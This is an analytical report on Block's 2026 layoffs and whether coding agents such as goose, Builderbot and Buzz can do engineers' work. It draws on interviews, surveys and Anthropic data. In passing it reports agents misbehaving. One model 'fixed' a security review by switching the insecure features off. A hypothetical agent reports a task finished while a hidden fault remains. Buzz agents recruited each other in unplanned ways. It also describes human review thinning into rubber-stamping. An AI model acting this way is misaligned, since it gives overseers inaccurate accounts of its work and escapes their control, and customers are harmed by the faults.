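There is better support for the view that management expected AI to do the work soon. The best evidence would be what Block's leaders wrote to each other before they decided, including Dorsey's detailed note to the board, which Block has not published. Their public statements point this way. Dorsey stressed how fast the tools were improving, and Jennings said only that three people might now do the work of 14. The timing also fits. Dorsey said the cut took under three weeks from idea to execution, so the performance reviews were probably under way before he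 had the idea. By their own account, Block's leaders had changed their opinion of what a small team could do after December, whereas the company's over-hiring had not become four times worse since the start of February. The approaching results announcement may have hurried them, since it was a natural moment to present a large saving to investors.

A target, budget or list of names from before December 2025 that called for a cut of similar size would prove that Block had relabelled an older plan as an AI layoff. The known plan was to cut ten percent of staff, or about 1,000 people, roughly a quarter of the number who left. A larger plan could exist, because companies keep such plans private and Block's promise of wider margins by 2026 gave it a reason to make one. But nothing public shows that Block meant to lose 4,000 people before its leaders became convinced about coding agents.

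The most likely explanation is that Dorsey did believe AI would soon let Block operate with 6,000 people, and that Block's earlier over-hiring made the cuts less risky. An overstaffed company can be wrong about AI and still keep its service running, because some of the people it lays off were not essential. That also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the company was right about AI.

If Square and Cash App each had a team of 14 working on refunds, merging them into a single team of 14 would remove 14 jobs without any AI. Shrinking that team to three would remove another 11, and would probably require AI. Block could then truthfully say that three people with coding agents were doing what 28 people used to do, although 14 of the 25 lost jobs had been duplicates. To separate the two causes across the company, Block would have to publish which teams overlapped and how large each was just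 before the cut.

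## Timothy Lee's case: agents write the code, programmers direct and check it

For *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) interviewed more than a dozen programmers and managers outside Block about how coding agents affect programmers' jobs. He disagrees both with people who think the tools do little and with people who think the tools have made programmers unnecessary.

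### What programmers told Lee

Lee set out to check a viral claim from earlier that month. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, had written that he was "no longer needed" for the technical work of his job. Lee's interviews persuaded him that this was an exaggeration. Agents did not consistently turn a single request into software ready for customers. People still made the big architectural decisions, such as how the parts of a system fit together and where it keeps its data. They also wrote detailed instructions for the agent and checked the code it produced.

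One interviewee, Jim Muller, used to manage people at Google and now writes software for two small companies he founded with his wife. He compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer", but believed it had dramatically increased his productivity. Both can be true because a fast but careless assistant is useful to someone experienced enough to catch its mistakes.

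A manager of 20 programmers at a non-profit told Lee that agents had helped his team more than double its monthly pull requests over the past year, though he saw downsides too. Pull requests are a rough measure of output, but the increase is believable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests. The average developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

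A dozen or so interviews can show that a way of working exists, but not how common it is. Muller reads Lee's newsletter, so he is probably more interested in AI than most programmers. Lee's account describes February 2026. He wrote that it was hard to predict what future models would be able to do, and the models have improved a good deal since.

### Shumer's case

Shumer (2026) describes an ordinary Monday in *Something big is happening in AI*, which Fortune ran in shortened form on 11 February. He tells the agent what an app should do and roughly how it should look, then leaves the computer for four hours. The agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and changes whatever falls short. Shumer says the result is usually perfect when he tests it. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the agent through its edits. He thinks many people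 underestimate the tools because they use free versions, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones.

Shumer expects the same thing to happen to other jobs. He writes that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term, and that if AI "even kind of works" at a task now, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. He also says the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and that personal trust, legal accountability and regulation will slow them in some fields.

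Other experienced programmers described a similar change. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. Chilson and Frazier (2026) call Shumer's essay irresponsible in their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, but agree with him that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed.

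Shumer sells AI software and Cherny runs a coding agent, so both have a commercial interest in the claim, though their accounts may still be true. A bigger problem is that Shumer's example is a new app, with no old code to break and no other team to consult. Even on that Monday, he chose what to build, described it and tested it. He and Lee agree that a person still does these things but disagree about how much work they involve.

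Tests by METR, a non-profit research group, help explain how two careful observers could describe the same tools so differently. METR measures how long a software task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own engineering by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, puts this at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Shumer recommended. Anyone who regularly sees an agent finish a day and a half of work will be impressed, but if half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, someone has to check the work to find the failures.

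Few users claim as much as Shumer does. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on an Anthropic survey of roughly 9,700 people in many kinds of jobs. About 4% thought Claude could already do their entire job.

### Who writes the code

The best-supported part of Lee's account is that agents now write much of the code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code's release in February 2025. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored by April 2026. Neither company is typical, since Anthropic makes Claude Code and the other company gives its engineers unlimited use of such tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites broader surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026,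 though the second survey was smaller.

Companies also give agents smaller tasks when customers depend on the result. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers of large business software usually gave agents small, well-defined tasks that took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. For prototypes, one developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes. The interviews predate the models of late 2026, but they show that leaving an agent alone for four hours, as Shumer did, was far from ordinary practice at such companies.

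*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice about the time they spent on six activities, from design to review. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing was the only activity that took more time on average, and it scored only 3.15 on a scale where 3 meant no change. The rise in that score between the two rounds could easily be due to chance.

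Programmers spend some of the time they save on writing code doing extra work, not just reviewing. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including internal tools and small repairs that nobody had found time for. One engineer's job had nonetheless become at least 70% reviewing and revising code.

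### Who decides what to build and how

In August 2025 Anthropic's staff mostly did design work themselves. One engineer delegated everything possible, from new features to debugging, but did the "high-level thinking and design" personally. But the share of the company's Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code had risen from 1% in February to 10% in August.

The largest set of data on this division comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and listed the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and the execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution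 decisions.

This supports Lee, but it also means Claude made about three in ten of the planning decisions. The true figure is probably higher, because the analysis left out sessions in which the agent runs without human involvement, and Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of use.

Planning has since become more of a joint activity. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examined what four prominent early adopters wrote about their methods in 2025, then surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026 about who should do each of 19 tasks. Among the 171 who used agents, two tasks had clearly moved from the human alone to human and agent together, namely planning and managing context (choosing what information the agent sees). The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and most respondents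 worked in Germany, so the survey is only a rough guide to the profession.

The invented café example shows what work this leaves for people. An agent asked to fix the tip screen may notice that three parts of the codebase calculate tips separately, and may propose replacing them with one shared calculation. That may well be a good architectural suggestion, but if another team is about to rewrite the refund code, this may be the wrong month to do it. The agent can take the other team's plan into account only if somebody has told it about the plan or written it down where the agent can look.

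Design decisions are also moving to a later stage. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590, with different groups answering different questions. Of those asked, 44% agreed that people submitting pull requests discuss the design less beforehand than they used to, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees said they can now quickly have an agent build a design and see how it works. One described settling the design and the code together in a single pull request. A person may still approve the architecture, but only after the agent has built a version of it. A finished version is harder to reject than an idea and gives the reviewer more to think about.

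People still have a clearer advantage in choosing goals. Anthropic tested this on its own researchers' sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that models improve on poor choices more often than on strong ones, though they are weaker evidence about software architecture because the sessions involved research problems.

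### How much instruction agents need

Lee's claim that people must write detailed instructions has held up least well. Anthropic says its engineers now set the goal but no longer need to specify the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure one that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

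That example is favourable, but the overall numbers have moved in the same direction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged the results, so the exact level is uncertain, but a 50-point rise is hard to dismiss. Most of these engineers also work on code that the company's own staff know well and can explain.

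Shorter instructions still have to come from someone who understands the problem. In the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices achieved success that could be confirmed from the record, for example by passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. The agent also took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert, compared with five for a novice. The comparison controlled for the type of work, its estimated value and whether the user had a software job, but experts may differ from novices in other ways.

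The knowledge that mattered was mainly about the task, not programming. An accountant who has never programmed in Python, but knows exactly which rules a script for checking accounts must enforce, counted as an expert at that task. People in software jobs had confirmed success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group.

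This finding complicates Lee's conclusion that agents aren't making programmers obsolete. Even if someone always has to direct the agent, that person could be an accountant or a product manager. For now the finding applies best to small, separate pieces of software. Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterward, and an error in a script that one accountant runs each month would do much less harm than an error in the system that takes payments for millions of shops.

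D. Richard Hipp, who created the widely used database software SQLite, has compared coding agents to SQL in a way that supports Lee's case. In remarks that Willison quoted in July 2026, he recalled that companies once paid programmers to write COBOL code to search large sets of data. SQL then let people specify the data they wanted, but the programmers stayed, he said, and their job "changed a little bit". The comparison is imperfect because a request in SQL has one defined meaning, while an agent may have to guess what a request in English means.

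Agents' guesses go wrong most often in old and very large codebases. One developer told Newman and colleagues that an agent can't easily tell which of several styles in an old codebase is current and which the team is trying to get rid of. Another, who worked in a collection of more than 20,000 projects, found that AI might miss how a project had solved the same problem before. In such codebases, it still helps to give detailed instructions and to write down what the team knows but has never recorded. Block's code is old enough for this to matter, even after the improvement of December 2025.

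Instructing an agent takes time, but correcting it seems to take more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) collected 67 substantive answers about what had taken up people's time when they used coding agents. Of these, 49% described output that was wrong or poor, often in a way that looked plausible. Another 21% mentioned writing prompts, managing context and steering, and 18% mentioned checking the output. Even so, more technical users said agents had lowered their mental load (51%) than said agents had raised it (31%).

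### Who checks the result

Agents can now do much of their own checking. The journalist Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers for the New York Times Magazine. In a passage that Willison quoted in March 2026, Thompson wrote that programmers can "tether" AI to reality by making it run the code. Few other professions have a test like that; lawyers, for example, can't run a brief to see whether it works.

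Agents can do very large jobs if they have a good enough test. In August Willison quoted the programmer Paul Dix on a project in which AI wrote a million lines of code to move a program from one language to another. The AI could compare the new version with the old one, and it refined the new version over a couple of months until it was reliable. Dix thought people could get highly complex software from AI if they gave it proper direction and built a system to verify the results.

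Most changes have no older version to compare with, so tests cover only the problems that a person or an agent thought of. That is how the tip option in the invented example froze the British tills. Newman and colleagues heard about a real case in an email product. The agent had fixed the reported problem, but its change would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team realised this only after merging it.

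A second agent can review what the first one writes. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges. When the company tested it on old changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website and missed the rest. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs.

Review has become the bottleneck because agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where the data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 from early 2025 to April 2026. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company coped largely by having software do more of the reviewing.

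| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

Lee's statement that people verify the code was only partly true there by the spring. Nearly a third of pull requests received no human review, and about half received only an approval without comments. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later withdrew, which is some evidence that quality did not drop suddenly. They did not measure incidents, which matter more to a payments company.

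Reviewers say their job has become harder. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, which ran from late July to late August 2026, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Of the respondents, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Pull requests more often had too many changes, and the developers who submitted them more often struggled to explain their own changes. One developer asked a colleague about a piece of code and learned that the AI had written it that way and the colleague had left it.

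The same survey shows reviewers moving towards the work that Lee assigns to people. In it, 71% agreed that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One reason is that agents had cleared up many small faults before a person looked. Another is that some reviewers had no time for the details and skipped them. The survey doesn't show how much of the shift each reason explains.

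Using AI to review code didn't solve the problem of volume. Of the 2,590 people surveyed, 82% had used it, and most of them thought it made their reviews faster and better. Yet users found it slightly harder to keep up than non-users did. The most likely explanation is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. Respondents found it more useful for the programmer who wrote a change to have an agent check it and fix any problems before asking a colleague to review it.

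Ververs and colleagues found that both agent users and non-users still overwhelmingly hold developers responsible for an agent's mistakes. That gives programmers a reason to keep checking the agent's work even when it is usually right, but it doesn't give them more time to do so.

### Muller's junior engineer, nine months later

Muller's comparison with a junior engineer is partly out of date. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. An agent that finds bugs experienced engineers missed, or does three days of troubleshooting in two hours, isn't working at a junior level.

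The word "reckless" has held up better. In autumn 2026 Willison described a software team that asked GPT-6 Astra, then one of OpenAI's newest models, to apply the fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working, because the model had secured the insecure features by switching them off and had marked them to be turned on again later. A person would notice that mistake within minutes. The mail fault was harder to notice because the change looked right, and nobody caught it before it was merged.

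Shumer predicted that in six months AI would do nearly perfectly whatever it "kind of" did in February. That has not happened in programming. The six months ended in August, while Newman and colleagues were running their survey. 40% of their respondents said they came across subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 26% said less often. Part of the increase may be because they see more changes. Shumer's broader point about the speed of progress looks much stronger, given how quickly agents became able to work from a goal alone.

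Lee's arrangement also depends on people who can tell good code from bad. Programmers have traditionally learned this by writing code and having a senior colleague criticise it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer felt like a "pass through" to the author's language model. In 2025, some of Anthropic's engineers had also feared losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Better models might make those skills less important, but a company can't count on that when deciding whom to train.

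### How many programmers the remaining work needs

In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Lee and reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches a certain level of ability. But Block still employs programmers too, and it could accept everything Lee says about their work yet need far fewer of them.

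How many programmers a company needs depends on the work that agents don't speed up. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer spends 40% of her week writing code and 60% on everything else. If agents took over all the writing and nothing else changed, she could do a week's work in three days. A team of 14 could then shrink to eight or nine. To shrink it to three, as in Jennings's example, the company would also have to cut the other work by almost two-thirds.

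Some of that is plausible. Agents now help with planning, need less instruction and test much of what they write, and a smaller team spends less time in meetings. Human review is the hardest work to reduce. If Block lost about half its engineers and the rest together produced as many pull requests as the full team had, each of them would have twice as many to review. That is roughly the increase He and colleagues measured at a company that had kept its engineers, where people stopped reviewing nearly a third of the changes.

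## How Block's agents goose and Builderbot work

Block has two main tools for reducing the work left for people, including review. The first is goose, its open-source agent harness. The second is Builderbot, an internal system based on goose that can turn a request in a chat message into a finished pull request.

Block's agent goose runs on large language models, though some news reports have described it as one. Block does not make large language models itself. Dhanji Prasanna, then Block's chief technology officer, told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that the company built only smaller models, for customer service and risk, and a few others for research. He compared a language model to "a brain in a jar" that can only chat, and said goose gives it arms and legs. Goose therefore gets better whenever the models do, even if Block changes nothing, and every other company that pays for the same models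 gets the same improvement.

### The loop

Suppose the engineer in the invented café example asks goose to find every place where the codebase calculates a tip. According to goose's documentation, goose sends the model her request along with a list of tools, such as ones for searching files and running commands. The model replies with short structured text that names the search tool and what to search for. goose runs the search and sends back the results, and the model's next reply might name a tool for opening one of the files. This continues until the model replies with an ordinary answer instead of a tool request. goose then waits for the engineer's next message.

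goose also trims the conversation as it works, because a model can take in only so much text at once and model companies usually charge by the amount. It deletes old or irrelevant material, has smaller and faster models summarise long results, and edits a few lines of a large file instead of having the model rewrite the whole file. The documentation describes this largely as a way to save money, but it can also affect the quality of the work, since the model can no longer follow an instruction that still mattered if goose has deleted it.

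Models often make requests that name a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a setting, or are valid but fail when goose runs them. Several such failures in a session are normal, according to goose's guide to error handling. goose sends the error message back to the model, often with a hint about how to recover, and the model tries again, so the user may never notice the failure.

This works only when a mistake produces an error message. In the café example, the new tip code would run without errors on American test orders, so the model would get no error showing that the code would freeze tills in Britain. The tests would pass and the model would report that it had finished.

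### Tools and models

goose connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to other software. Someone writes a small program, which goose calls an extension, that lists what an agent can do with a particular service. The Google Drive extension, for example, includes a tool for searching documents. Any agent that follows the standard can use the same extension, so nobody has to build a separate connection for each agent.

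Anthropic released the standard. In *Building an AI Native Engineering Org*, a conference talk about leading AI adoption at Block, Jones (2026) said that Block worked on the first version as a design partner. Block (2025) told investors that it had connected goose to about 150 services by November 2025. Prasanna gave the example of asking goose for a third-quarter marketing report. The agent can fetch the figures from the company's database, use programming tools to draw the charts, and email the result as a PDF.

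The user also chooses the model. goose's website lists more than 15 providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Prasanna said Block's staff could choose from 10 or 20 models. Many liked Anthropic's Claude for coding, while people who wanted to keep everything on their laptops ran open models such as Qwen. goose can also pass a request to a rival agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which then runs its own tools.

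Block said in an engineering post from early 2026 that it paid for many competing tools because no clear winner had emerged and the best one kept changing. Much of what Dorsey calls Block's AI therefore comes from other companies. Block itself built the software that connects their models to its code, and has worked to make that code easier for agents to use.

### Permissions and sub-agents

goose's guide to permissions describes four modes. In chat-only mode, the model can't use any tools. Manual approval makes goose ask before it acts, and smart approval lets low-risk actions through and asks about the rest. In autonomous mode, which is the default, goose can change and delete files without asking.

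Even in the two approval modes, goose requests approval only for actions it classifies as writing, such as editing or deleting a file. The language model does the classifying, which the guide describes as only a "best effort", so the model that proposes a harmful action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. Users in these modes can set a firmer limit by banning a tool completely, which goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* suggests for login credentials and critical system files.

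Prasanna thought early users worried more than they needed to. goose acts with the user's access rights, so it can't open the finance department's data for a salesperson who isn't allowed to see it. This is less reassuring for engineers, because their own access may be enough to do serious damage. But these are the public version's settings, and a company can impose stricter ones on its staff.

For larger jobs, goose can start sub-agents, temporary copies that each take one part of the work. In the café example, one might read the code for the till and another the code for receipts, and each would return its findings to the main conversation. They work one after another unless the user asks for them to run in parallel. By default, each gets 25 turns and five minutes, according to goose's *Subagents*. If one fails or runs out of time, goose receives nothing from it, even if it had almost finished.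 Sub-agents can't start more sub-agents. They are available only in autonomous mode, so an engineer who wants to approve each action can't use them.

Someone or something still has to divide up the job. In *goose as conductor*, Abati (2026) calls this orchestration, the layer that decides "who does what and when". Builderbot does this across Block's whole codebase.

### Preparing the codebase for agents

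In 2025 agents could do only part of the work on Block's older code. Prasanna said that the engineers who used goose most generated perhaps 30% to 40% of their code with it in old codebases. On the goose project itself, goose wrote every pull request. Agents struggled with codebases of 10 million lines, and with software that only Block used, because the models had not seen it in training. Prasanna was promoting goose at the time and had no layoff to defend, so his remarks support the later claim by Dorsey and Jennings that old code was a real obstacle until late 2025.

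Jones remembers that year as frustrating. Her usage statistics showed that about 90% of Block's engineers were using AI, but Dorsey did not believe it because customers weren't getting new features any faster. He was right about the pace of new features. Most engineers were still using AI for autocomplete and questions.

In August 2025 she started a programme in which 50 engineers spent 30% of their time preparing Block's code for agents. They wrote instruction files for agents, covering how to build and test each part of the codebase, which style to follow and what to avoid. One of Block's largest repositories, or stores of code, contains more than 40,000 source files and 650 services. It has general instructions at the top level and additional instructions for individual services.

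The group also split complex jobs into three sessions. In the first, an agent researched the relevant code and wrote down what it found. In the second, an agent read those notes and wrote a detailed plan, which it carried out in the third. Starting a new session each time kept the conversation short and made the agent less likely to drift from the task.

Within three months of the programme's launch, the amount of AI-written code had risen 69% and the number of automated pull requests had grown 21-fold, according to Block's engineering post. The post gives no starting numbers, so pull requests could have gone from 10 to 210. Both increases came before the improvement in models that Dorsey dates to December, so better models were not the only reason agents began to cope with Block's code. Engineers did a lot of the groundwork, and someone has to keep those files accurate as the code changes.

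By then, some engineers were running so many agents that their laptops ran out of memory and the agents interfered with each other. Block moved the agents to separate computers in the cloud. A small group of engineers began building an orchestrator and a machine-readable map of the company's 25,000 repositories that shows how its services connect. This appears to be the system Block later announced as Builderbot.

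Block cut its workforce before most engineers had learned to work this way. According to the early 2026 post, the largest group of engineers ran one agent at a time, and the second largest ran three to five. The 14 agents Jennings described were far more than normal. Block hoped to have most of its engineers comfortable with orchestrators by the end of 2026. Jones, by contrast, said that the day before the layoffs, she felt she had built an "autonomous engineering org". Both accounts can be true if the system worked but only a minority used it fully.

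Jones asked in her talk whether her work had led to her colleagues' dismissal, but did not answer. She put the engineering organisation at 3,500 people, while Prasanna said it had more than 3,000. Both figures are lower than the 4,000-plus in Lenny's Newsletter, so Block may have lost more than half its engineers, though this is a rough guess.

### One change, with Builderbot

Block (2026) announced Builderbot publicly on 17 June. Staff can mention it in Slack, the company's chat program, with a short description of what they need, or assign it a ticket in the software that teams use to track their work. If the café owner's tip option went through Builderbot, the work might be divided like this:

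| Stage | Builderbot's work | A person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Reads the Slack message or ticket | Whether the option is worth building |
| Research and planning | Finds the three places that calculate tips and proposes a change | Which approach to take, if anyone steps in |
| Writing | Edits a separate copy of the code and writes tests | None, unless someone redirects it |
| Checking | Runs the tests and AI review, then fixes the problems they find | None |
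| Pull request | Submits the change and responds to comments | Whether to approve it |
| Release | Waits for a decision | Whether to give the change to customers |

People do not use every opportunity to step in. Jones described a case in which an engineer wrote in Slack that a product might have a bug. A colleague asked Block's agent to look, and it found the faulty line and offered three fixes. Two engineers preferred the first, so the agent wrote it and opened a pull request. The process took five minutes. The engineers made the design decision, but they chose from options the agent had prepared. With a routine ticket, an agent can make the plan itself, and nobody needs to look at it until review.

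Jones said that anyone at Block could ask the agent in Slack to fix a bug or build a feature. A product manager could request the tip option without finding an engineer to write it, although someone would still have to judge whether the code was safe to release.

Builderbot also makes it easier for engineers to work outside their own area. Block says a Cash App engineer can use it to change a Square service she has never worked on. If that works well, Block needs fewer specialists who know only one service. Block's codebase has hundreds of millions of lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the agents have to use the map and the instruction files to find the relevant parts. If the map or the files are out of date, the agents may miss something, although Block describes Builderbot as understanding the full context of its codebase.

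The review system also combines company-wide checks with checks written by individual teams. According to Block's *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence*, agents run the tests on their own copy of the code before submitting it. A single command then starts a set of AI checks, each run by its own sub-agent. The sub-agents work in parallel, and the system combines their findings into one report. The payments team can write a check for card-security rules, for example, while company-wide checks cover matters such as how services should communicate. Jones said that when the AI reviewer found a problem, another agent fixed it and added the correction to the pull request, so the code was already in fairly good shape when an engineer saw it.

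This would prevent the fault in the British tills if someone had written a check for prices that already include tax. If nobody had, an AI reviewer might still spot the problem, but Block has not published how often its reviewers catch faults of this kind. Builderbot also reads reports of past incidents and proposes new checks, which people accept or reject. That should make the same fault less likely to happen twice. Block's reliability engineers, who keep the live service running, already use Builderbot to manage incidents, according to Search IT Operations.

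It is less clear how carefully people read the code before approving it. In 2025 Prasanna described a version of goose that tried to fix security holes automatically. He said that a person had to read everything and be sure the fix was right before it reached customers. In its 2026 post on the review system, Block says that people give "the final stamp of approval" after AI has done the initial analysis. The rule may not have changed, but approving a change based on an AI's report takes much less time than reading the code closely.

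ZenML's *Agentic Code Reviewers as System Protectors* (2026) warns that people tend to trust sophisticated automation too much, so Block's reviewers could become rubber stamps. It also criticises Block for giving no figures on how well the system works. Jones said that engineers were producing three or four times as many pull requests and getting stuck in reviews, and that AI reviewers had "stop[ped] the bleeding just a bit".

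### Buzz: a workspace for staff and agents

Sharing one agent in Slack also made it unclear whose access rights the agent should use when several people gave it instructions. Staff spent time copying an agent's answers into Slack and pasting their colleagues' replies back to the agent. Block's *Buzz!*, a post by one of the engineers behind the new workspace, says agents had made "individual work faster and teamwork slower".

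Buzz, the open-source workspace Block released in July, has channels and messages like Slack's, but it can also store code and handle pull requests. According to PYMNTS, Dorsey said Block built it to depend less on Slack and on GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

A team can open a Buzz channel for a single feature or bug and close it when the work is done. One agent with an expensive model keeps track of the whole job and directs cheaper, faster agents that write, test and review the code. The team can watch the agents and correct them as they work. The discussion, the test results and the final decision to merge the change stay together, so an engineer can return six months later and find out why the team rejected an obvious fix. Agents in the channel can also consider the plans the team discusses there.

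Buzz also changes who gets credit or blame for an agent's work. The agent goose acts as its user, which Prasanna had presented as a safeguard. The Buzz post calls this "weird" and "dangerous", because colleagues can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. In Buzz, each agent signs its work with its own cryptographic key, and its owner signs a statement of what the agent may do. The company can give an agent narrower rights than its owner has, and can withdraw them without locking the owner out. Knowing whether an engineer or an agent changed a piece of code is useful at a payments company.

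The agents have more freedom in other ways. According to the post, they have recruited each other and divided up work in ways nobody planned. This may save engineers from coordinating them, but it also makes a group of agents harder to predict.

Buzz is too new to have played a part in the February layoffs. Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) describes Buzz's code storage as early, and the engineer's post reports "giant chasms" between the plan and the current product. Neither gives a figure for how much of Block's own code passes through Buzz.

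### How much of Block's code agents write and review

Block published its first figures since the layoffs in its *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and gave the June figure for Builderbot in its public announcement. Pulse 2.0, a business news site, reported Block's broader claim about June.

| Period in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Early April | Builderbot made 15% of production code changes almost autonomously |
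| First two weeks of April | Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90% of requests to change production code |
| June | Builderbot merged about 1,500 pull requests a week, or about 15% of production code changes |
| June | AI agents helped write and review nearly all production code changes |

The 15% and "nearly all" figures are compatible because they describe different amounts of help. Out of every 100 changes, Builderbot might take 15 to the point of release. Engineers might direct an agent through most of the other 85, rewriting some of its code and rejecting some of its ideas. Both groups count as changes that AI helped write, as would a change in which an agent wrote three lines and an engineer wrote 300.

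Block says in its shareholder letter that people stepped in on the 15% only to make the final decision to release the change. Block does not repeat that condition in its June announcement and describes engineers steering Builderbot while it works, so the 1,500 weekly pull requests may include some that took more human effort.

Builderbot's share was about the same in June as in April, and Block gave the same figure for its activity both times, over 200,000 operations a day. Builderbot's share may have stopped growing, or Block may have reused its April numbers. The activity figure works out to roughly 900 operations for every pull request Builderbot merged, but it is hard to interpret because Block has not defined an operation, and many of the operations were probably part of reviews of other people's code.

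The 15% figure has the clearest implication for jobs. If those changes had previously taken an average amount of work, and Builderbot removed nearly all of it, Block could make the same changes with about 15% fewer engineers. The real saving is probably smaller. According to Block's engineering post, teams began by giving agents simple, well-understood tickets. If the automated changes would have taken engineers half as long as the others, they represent only about 8% of the work. Some may also be small repairs that nobody would otherwise have made, which save no existing work.

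The claim that agents help with nearly all changes could matter much more, but it doesn't include how much time they save. If agents halve the time an engineer spends on each change, Block needs far fewer engineers for the same output. If they save a few minutes of typing but add a few minutes of checking, Block needs about as many as before. Even if Builderbot had removed 15% of the work, Block could halve its engineering staff and maintain its output only if the other changes took about 40% less engineering time.

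The figure for review is similarly limited, because although AI tools looked at over 90% of change requests, people still had to approve changes before release. Block's June numbers work out to about 10,000 production changes a week. If it kept half of the 3,500 engineers that Jones mentioned, each would have to approve about six a week. An engineer could read six small changes carefully, but the people who know the oldest and most important systems probably have to approve the most, and some of them left in February.

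## Whether Block's engineers produce more

Block reports that each of its engineers now makes far more changes to its software than in January 2026. It gives a ratio without the numbers of changes and engineers, so outsiders can check only whether the figures are consistent with each other and how significant they would be if correct.

### The figures since September 2025

When Block announced the layoffs in February, Ahuja said that production code shipped per engineer had risen more than 40% since September. That figure is for the larger workforce Block had before the cut.

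Block reported a much bigger figure next. In its first-quarter letter to shareholders, on 7 May, it wrote that production code changes per engineer were "up over 2.5x compared to January" as of mid-April. That could mean 3.5 times the January level, but SiliconANGLE's *Block raises 2026 outlook after first-quarter earnings beat, accelerating gross profit growth* (2026) took it to mean 2.5 times. A later figure supports that reading. On the August earnings call, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift (2026), Block put the rise since the start of the year at 150%, which is equivalent to 2.5 times the starting level.

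Output per engineer therefore seems to have been about the same in August as in mid-April. It may have levelled off, or Block may have reused its spring figure, as it may also have done for Builderbot's share of changes. A plateau would matter because Dorsey's argument for cutting early relied on the tools continuing to improve.

The February and April figures cover overlapping periods, so multiplying them does not show that each engineer produces 3.5 times as much as in September. The February figure covers September to February, and the April figure starts in January. "Code shipped" and "code changes" may also be different measures.

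VectorShift also reports that Square shipped 130 new features in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. On the same call, an analyst asked Dorsey for evidence that the reorganisation was on track. He answered that "the biggest proof point is our shipping velocity", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

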